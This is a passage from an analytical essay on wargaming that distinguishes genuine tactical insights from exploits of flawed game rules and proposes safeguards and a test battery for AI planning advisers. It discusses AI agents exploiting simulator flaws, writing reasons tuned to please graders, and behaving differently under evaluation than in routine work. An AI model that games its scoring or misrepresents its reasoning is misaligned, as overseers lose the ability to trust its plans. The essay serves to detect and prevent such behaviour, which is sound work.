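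According to Carlson, Roberts also assumed that U-boats would not fire from outside the escorts, that they fired from inside the convoy's lanes and that they dived afterwards, but German records contradict all three assumptions. Lloyd and colleagues call the unit's tactics highly effective and say that the most successful captains did attack from inside. Roberts most likely mistook one common method for the only one. A search around the whole convoy could still find a U-boat that had attacked in some other way, which may be why the manoeuvre was useful even though his explanation was partly mistaken.

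The outside checks were also weaker than they look. Horton was describing British submarines in an earlier war, and he was asked a leading question. In a later game he played the submarine and reportedly lost five times in a row to Janet Okell, one of the unit's young staff. Carlson believes that Roberts, who was adjudicating, skewed the results, and notes that Horton's biography gives a different account. A replay under another umpire could have settled the matter.

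Raspberry's use at sea doesn't show how much it contributed to the victory either. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the Allied defeat of the U-boats in May 1943 to a combination of more escorts, better weapons and sensors, training, tactics and air cover. But the core idea came from combat and survived in later manoeuvres, so it was not an artifact of the game. The evidence supports the claim that the game refined a tactic from the sea and taught it well. About 5,000 officers took the unit's course, and Carlson considers that training the unit's real success.

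### Red's strike in Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military wargame that cost $250 million. In Hanson's account, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the Red force, which played a minor Middle Eastern power. Red sank most of the much stronger American fleet on the first day. The umpires refloated the fleet, restarted the game and restricted what Red could do.

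Those who read the strike as an insight can point to the fact that a fleet close to a hostile coast may face more missiles at once than its defences can stop, especially if the enemy fires first. Others, mostly in wargamers' informal discussions, read it as an artifact of a simulation that gave Red abilities no real force has, such as motorcycle messengers who delivered orders instantly and small boats that carried missiles too heavy for them. Both readings could be right if the weakness is real and the simulation exaggerated it.

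Anderson and Dilegge (2015) report in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the umpires restored Blue's fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. If the umpires had recorded which removal saved the fleet and asked whether a real enemy would have that capability, they would have had most of what they needed to tell whether Red had exploited the rules or found a strategic insight. But they were removing capabilities to keep the accompanying live exercises going, and the promised analysis of the earlier runs did not happen. Anderson played on the Red team, so his account is partisan.

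Hanson accepts that umpires may overturn a result to serve a game's other aims or correct a gross error, provided they document what they did and why. He adds that failing to keep this record often does more harm than the intervention.

Blue also never got a fair chance to answer the strike, because no replay let it redeploy its ships while Red kept its weapons. Hanson reports that Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, defended Van Riper's methods and the lessons they offered. His testimony is some evidence that the strike was a strategic insight, since a losing commander usually has more reason to blame the rules.

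Later wars provide partial parallels. In April 2022 Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with missiles fired from the shore. From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea shot down missiles and drones for more than a year without losing a ship. These cases suggest that the danger is real, but neither involved a surprise salvo against a whole fleet, so they can't show that Red would have sunk most of the fleet in a day. Anderson and Dilegge criticize a senior officer for declaring the exercise's concepts "validated", because a single wargame can't validate anything. For the same reason, Van Riper's victory can't validate his tactics.

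### AlphaGo and "outside-the-box" ideas

A move in the board game Go only has to work in Go, so none of its success can be an artifact of simplified rules, and the only question is whether it wins against good replies. Even that can be hard to judge from one game. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with a celebrated 78th move, which later analysis suggests would have failed if AlphaGo had answered correctly.

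Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School, extend the argument to war in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*. They propose that agents trained by reinforcement learning could supply "outside-the-box" insights that experienced planners would miss. Senior officers have had much the same training and careers, so they tend to think alike. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would not occur to him. Chess players have learned new tactics from programs, and a study that Black and Darken cite found that Go players made better decisions when they could see AlphaGo's reasoning.

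The chess and Go examples show that people can learn from a program when winning the game is the only aim. Black and Darken acknowledge that success in such games is hard to transfer to military operations because the games have fixed rules, and that winning is only a first step towards useful advice. They also point out that officers have similar careers. This is a good reason to expect unusual ideas from an agent, but not to expect good ones, because an agent without officers' training also lacks their practical knowledge, such as how tanks are refuelled.

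The paper's evidence consists of scores in Atlatl, the simulator described earlier, and scores alone can't show whether a tactic is an insight or an exploit. The paper describes no tactic that an experienced planner found both new and useful.

To check the claim, researchers could collect surprising winning moves from agents and an equal number from officers, hide who proposed each one and put them all through the same tests. Planners would also mark the moves they already knew. The claim would be supported if a larger share of the agents' moves were both sound and new. The researchers would have to report every move that failed, because a few successes among thousands of candidates would prove little. The evidence for a move would also be stronger if agents trained separately in two simulators with different combat and movement rules both found it.

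### The two mistakes

A staff can err by accepting an exploit or by discarding an insight, and a stricter set of tests makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Suppose one in ten surprising winning strategies is an insight, and each test passes 90 percent of insights and 30 percent of exploits. The third column assumes the tests err independently. The last column assumes instead that a tenth of the exploits pass every test because all the tests share the same error.

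| Tests passed | Insights discarded so far | Insights among the survivors | The same, with a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 19% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 34% | 90% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 96% | 39% |

If the tests are independent, a plan that passes all five is almost certainly an insight, but the staff will have discarded two in five of the genuine insights. If the tests share an error, insights never make up much more than 40 percent of the plans that pass, and tests after the third just discard more insights. Only a different kind of check, such as a field trial, could raise that percentage further.

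How sure a staff needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. If adopting an exploit loses L and adopting an insight gains G, a plan with probability p of being an insight is worth adopting when

p > L / (L + G).

If the loss from failure, L, would be nine times the gain from success, the probability of success, p, must exceed 90 percent. For a tactic that a battalion can try in training next month, p can be much lower because L is small.

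The balance of harms is reversed when the enemy makes the odd move. Suppose keeping a fleet further from the coast does 1 unit of harm and losing it to an unexpected salvo does 20. The precaution is worthwhile if the salvo has more than a 5 percent chance of working. Someone who thought Van Riper's strike was probably an artifact of the game still had good reason to plan against it.

People are also more likely to notice when an exploit was mistaken for an insight than when an insight was dismissed as an exploit, because an exploit fails visibly on the battlefield, while a discarded insight is usually forgotten. In an exception that Rubel describes, Naval War College games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that the US Navy would need the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands as bases on the way to relieving the Philippines. Officers who wanted to sail there directly from Hawaii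 still prevailed until the mid-1930s.

A staff can sometimes act on an idea without adopting all of it. Rubel thinks the Japanese planners should at least have searched more widely in the sector where an ambush might be waiting. That would have taken a few aircraft and left the rest of the Midway plan intact.

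## Designing exercises that resist exploitation

The six steps for judging an odd plan help only after the plan has won. Designers and umpires can act earlier by making exploits harder to find, less rewarding or easier to notice. Most of the advice on this comes from practitioners' experience. Epstein, for instance, matched eleven wargaming practices to failures in AI evaluation, but his experiment tested only four of the practices and parts of two more.

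### Umpires who may overrule the rules

The quickest defence against players who use fuel trucks to block tanks is for the umpire to rule that the tanks don't stop. According to Epstein's summary, the US Naval War College's handbook gives the lead adjudicator this power under semi-rigid adjudication, a compromise between two older practices. The Prussian games of the 1820s settled everything with tables and dice, and by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow.

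An umpire can stop an absurd move that no designer foresaw, but he can also block a sound move he dislikes or protect the side he favours. Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player and wants analysts to study umpires' behaviour as they study the players'. They could start by counting how often an umpire's changes help each side. If an umpire overrules nine results and eight of the changes help the same side, that is suspicious, because nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly only about 4 percent of the time. The other side may simply have tried more exploits, so someone should read the nine rulings before concluding that the umpire was biased.

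An umpire can guard against his own bias by asking an expert outside the game how long three unarmed truck companies would delay an armoured division, without saying whose trucks they are. He should then record the reason for his ruling and the result the rules would have given, so that analysts can work through the game with either result. Downes-Martin and colleagues would also bar sponsors and key stakeholders from adjudicating or playing Blue, and have them play Red instead. A British handbook that Epstein cites recommends rotating the umpires and having a separate group challenge their rulings.

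In Epstein's experiment, AI umpires that started from a rulebook were more consistent, though he did not test whether their rulings were right.

### What the players may see

Hiding the combat table keeps players from counting factors, but it also prevents them from telling the staff about errors, such as a figure for night flying that is twenty years out of date. Hidden rules restrain human players more than programs, because a program that practises on a game thousands of times will work out most of the table from the results.

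Secrecy also reduces trust. NATO Allied Command Transformation insists that players and sponsors must trust the adjudication, and players have little reason to trust a table they never see. Epstein repeats a rule of thumb that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source.

The staff can hide the tables from players during the game but show them to everyone else. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend written rules that the sponsor approves, and an independent review board with the power to examine the data, design, adjudication and analysis. After the game, the players can also see the tables and object to them. The designers then need new numbers for the next game with the same players, but this is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding errors like the one in the Naval War College's simulation.

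### How many people it takes to watch

Frank estimated that the close supervision he wanted needs one instructor for every three or four cadets. The 81 cadets in his 2011 study would have needed 21 to 27 instructors, and few schools could spare that many for three days.

Nobody can supervise a program this way. The agent that Goecks and colleagues trained in OpSim fought more than one battle a second, so reviewers can only sample its battles. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of battles, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Reviewers would do better to start with the highest-scoring and strangest battles, but they still have to recognise an exploit that looks like normal play, such as the armour's crossing of the wadi.

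### Varying the rules and the models

If a staff replays each plan under changed rules, five doubtful rules with two settings each give 32 versions. Changing one rule at a time takes only six, counting the original, but would miss the case where either of two rules is enough to stop the tanks. Eight well-chosen versions would catch that case because they include every combination of settings for any two rules twice.

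How much variation is enough depends on what the staff wants to conclude. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which studies simulated societies of language-model agents, proposes a scale of requirements for different kinds of claims. An exploratory finding needs checks that it holds when the prompt, random seed or model changes. A claim about what caused a result also needs plausible alternative versions of the simulation. Advice on a real campaign is a claim about policy, which needs the broadest coverage and the greatest precision.

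Games with human players can't meet such a standard. Appleget, Kline and Burks note that US joint doctrine requires staffs to wargame each course of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous ones, so a plan with three options needs six games. Staffs already lack the time and people for that, and they need to repeat the games when the plan is more than a year old. Playing eight versions of each game would bring the total to 48. It makes more sense to vary the rules in computer runs and give human players the one or two versions in which the results differ most.

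A staff can also score each plan in several games that different people built from different data. It then has to decide how to combine the scores, and the obvious method works poorly.

| Plan | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a flaw in game 1 | 95 | 40 | 40 | 58.3 | 40 | 40 |
| Sound in all three | 58 | 57 | 55 | 56.7 | 57 | 55 |

An adviser trained on the average of these invented scores still gains by finding one large flaw in one game. Using the median protects against a flaw in one of the three games. Using the lowest score protects against flaws in two, but then a single game with a pessimistic combat table can rule out every bold plan. The wargame designer Mouat, whom Epstein follows, also uses the median for rulings by panels of fewer than about twenty human experts, to reduce the effect of extreme views.

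Agreement between models or judges doesn't prove they are right. Epstein cites a 2026 audit by Roy and colleagues in which high agreement between judges did not mean a grading rubric was hard to exploit. The best evidence for variation is still the robotics experiments with varied simulators.

### Marking the reasons as well as the result

Downes-Martin thinks the reasoning behind players' decisions is more worth keeping than the decisions themselves. NATO Allied Command Transformation also expects players to explain their choices and staff to record the reasons for each adjudicated result. When an AI adviser proposes a plan, an expert can assess its stated reasons before learning how the plan scored.

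This takes expert time, and it gives the adviser something new to exploit. If developers train on the marks, the adviser will learn to write reasons that experts like, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the plan. The staff should therefore keep the marks out of training and be wary of reasons that merely sound right. Researchers often accept plausibility as evidence, though it is a weak standard. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

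The staff can ask the adviser which change to the scenario or the rules would ruin its plan, then make that change and replay the game. Such a prediction is harder to fake than an explanation. If the plan depends on landing at high tide, an adviser that understands it should name the tide. An adviser that answers "the truck plan fails if tanks may drive through trucks" has revealed the exploit, which is what the staff wants to find.

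### Exercises kept out of training

Developers can learn the quirks of any exercise they see, so the staff reserves some for the final test. If the reserved exercises have new scenarios but the old rules, they catch an adviser that memorised the port in an earlier scenario but miss one that learned to stop tanks with trucks, because that works on every road under those rules. Some of the reserved exercises therefore need different rules, preferably written by different designers. The reserved exercises should also be unpublished, because a language model may have read any exercise on the internet.

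Reserved exercises become less useful as developers use them. Suppose developers have 20 equally good versions of an adviser, and chance moves each version's score on the reserved exercises by a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 9 points above average by luck. If the developers release that version and quote its score, they have selected on the reserved exercises, and the score overstates how good the adviser is. Someone other than the developers should hold the exercises, and each set should be used for only one decision. This takes a lot of work, because good exercises take months to write.

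### Paying people to break the game

Downes-Martin and colleagues advise designers to look for a game's weak points, have playtesters try to break it, and then fix the flaws they find. The designers' own colleagues may not try very hard. A separate team has more incentive if it earns a fee for each exploit, provided an expert must first agree that the winning move would fail in a war. The staff should pay once for each underlying flaw, so that it doesn't pay three times when the same exploit works with fuel trucks, ambulances and field kitchens.

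Two teams that work apart can also show roughly how much they have missed. Suppose one finds 12 exploits, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team rediscovered half of the first team's list, so it probably found about half of everything, which suggests a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams have found 16 different exploits between them, so about four remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will usually be too low because both teams will tend to find the easy exploits.

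Fixing exploits one at a time may bring no benefit for a long time. Suppose the best plan that uses no exploits scores 70, and four exploits score 95, 88, 81 and 74. If the designer fixes the first, the planner recommends the second. The recommended plan may be just as useless until the designer has fixed all four, even though each fix lowers the top score and makes the game look more sensible.

A narrow fix can also leave the cause of an exploit in place. If the designer rules that supply units can't halt tanks, the player sends military police, and if the rule covers every unit below a certain strength, the player sends the weakest unit above it. Making the delay proportional to the blocking unit's strength removes these exploits. Trucks with no combat strength cause no delay, and splitting a battalion into three companies gains nothing because their delays add up to the battalion's.

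Whether the fixing ever ends depends on how many new exploits each fix creates. Let n be the number of exploits that beat the best honest plan at the start, and let r be the average number that each fix adds. The expected number of fixes is then

n / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. With 12 exploits at the start, it is 16 fixes if r is 0.25 and 120 if r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. Patching therefore converges when the designer replaces a bad rule with a simpler and more general one, and it can go on indefinitely when he adds exceptions that players can combine. He can ignore any exploit that scores below the best honest plan, since a planner looking for the top score won't choose it.

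Even then, clean searches are limited evidence. If 30 independent searches find no exploit, the chance that the next would find one could still be as high as 10 percent. That estimate applies only to searches of the same strength, so a better adviser needs a new round of searches.

### Whether to demand a safety case

Some industries with dangerous equipment require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI safety researchers have been drafting such cases for AI systems. A strict rule for wargames would bar any game run with language models from informing policy until someone has written a safety case for it that outsiders can audit. The case would have to cover the countermeasures above, including which exploits the testers found and how many probably remain.

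The strongest objection is that ordinary human wargames would fail too. Armed forces use them anyway, so it seems unfair to ask more of machines. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists among their limitations that they aren't reproducible or predictive, and adds that they can't validate anything by themselves. Downes-Martin and colleagues list three conditions that investigators have found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: researchers who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and experiments that nobody expects to repeat exactly. They write that all three are clearly present in wargaming, although this does not prove that anyone has cheated.

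The objection is right about human games, but programs differ from human players. A human player usually knows that tanks can push trucks aside and will say so in the debrief if asked. A program may not account for this, and it searches far more plans. Evidence about a program is also much easier to collect, because a staff can run it a thousand times overnight. Asking for a safety case is therefore reasonable when a game's result would support a real plan, but excessive when the game is meant only to raise questions. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends that use for human games too, and advises staffs to hold them early in a study, not as its final event.

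The handbook doesn't justify skipping the evidence, either. It classes games between programs as computer analysis, so the ordinary limits of wargames, such as being unrepeatable, don't apply to them.

### A test for an AI adviser

Suppose a staff wants an adviser that proposes plans for brigade-sized operations such as taking the port. The test below runs entirely offline. Vidra and colleagues ask for human review, expert validation and clear limits on autonomous action before any live evaluation of such tools. The numbers are a starting point, supported only by arithmetic.

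1. The staff writes down what the adviser is for and which results would bar it, before anyone sees a score.
2. The developers receive 100 exercises in two of the staff's games, with the full rules, and train on them as much as they like. A paid team has already attacked both games.
3. An independent office builds a third game from different data and writes 60 exercises for it, which the developers never see. It plants one flaw in each and keeps a repaired copy. It also checks that an honest plan can win every exercise, because an adviser that had no other way to win would tell the staff little by using the flaw.
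4. The adviser reads the third game's rules and recommends a plan for each exercise. The office replays every plan in the repaired copy. A plan that wins only in the flawed version relied on the flaw.
5. The office then replays the plans in eight versions of the repaired game, changing how odds are rounded, how long a turn lasts, how units delay each other, whether play continues past the announced last turn, and whether harm to civilians counts.
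6. Officers of the kind who would use the adviser plan 20 of the exercises alone and another 20 with its help.

| What the office reports | What bars the adviser |
|---|---|
| Plans that rely on a planted flaw and don't mention it | Any in the 60 |
| The adviser's average score and the unaided officers', on the same repaired exercises | The adviser scores lower |
| Winning plans that lose when only the rounding of odds or the length of a turn changes | More than one in ten |
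| Plans that break the law of war or widen the war, when the prompt states only the goal | Any that reviewers confirm |
| The same decisions, posed once as an exercise and once as routine staff work | Answers differ more than they do between identical runs |
| Flawed plans that officers accept, with and without the adviser | Officers accept more with it |

The comparison with officers matters because the third game may be harder than the other two. A fall in the adviser's score is worrying only if the officers' scores don't fall as well. The last row tests whether officers can catch an adviser's mistakes, since the usual argument for letting them use a fallible adviser is that they can.

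An adviser that points out a flaw doesn't fail for it, even if it also describes how to use the flaw. Allowing zero unmentioned flaws in 60 exercises stops 95 percent of advisers that would use a flaw one time in twenty, but it would also fail 45 percent of good advisers that would do so one time in a hundred. With 200 exercises and up to four failures allowed, about 95 percent of the good advisers would pass, and only about 3 percent of the worse ones would, but the office would have to write 140 more exercises. Either test covers only the kinds of flaw the office thought to plant.

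The office should also publish what Epstein calls an adjudication statement, a paragraph on how the exercises were graded. For this test, it would list the umpires' overruled results and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. It should also report every attempt. An adviser that uses a flaw one time in twenty has only a 5 percent chance of passing the test of 60, but if its developers may try five times with fresh exercises, it has about a 20 percent chance of passing at least once. Developers who fail should have to show what changed before trying again, and an adviser that passes should lose its approval whenever its developers retrain it.
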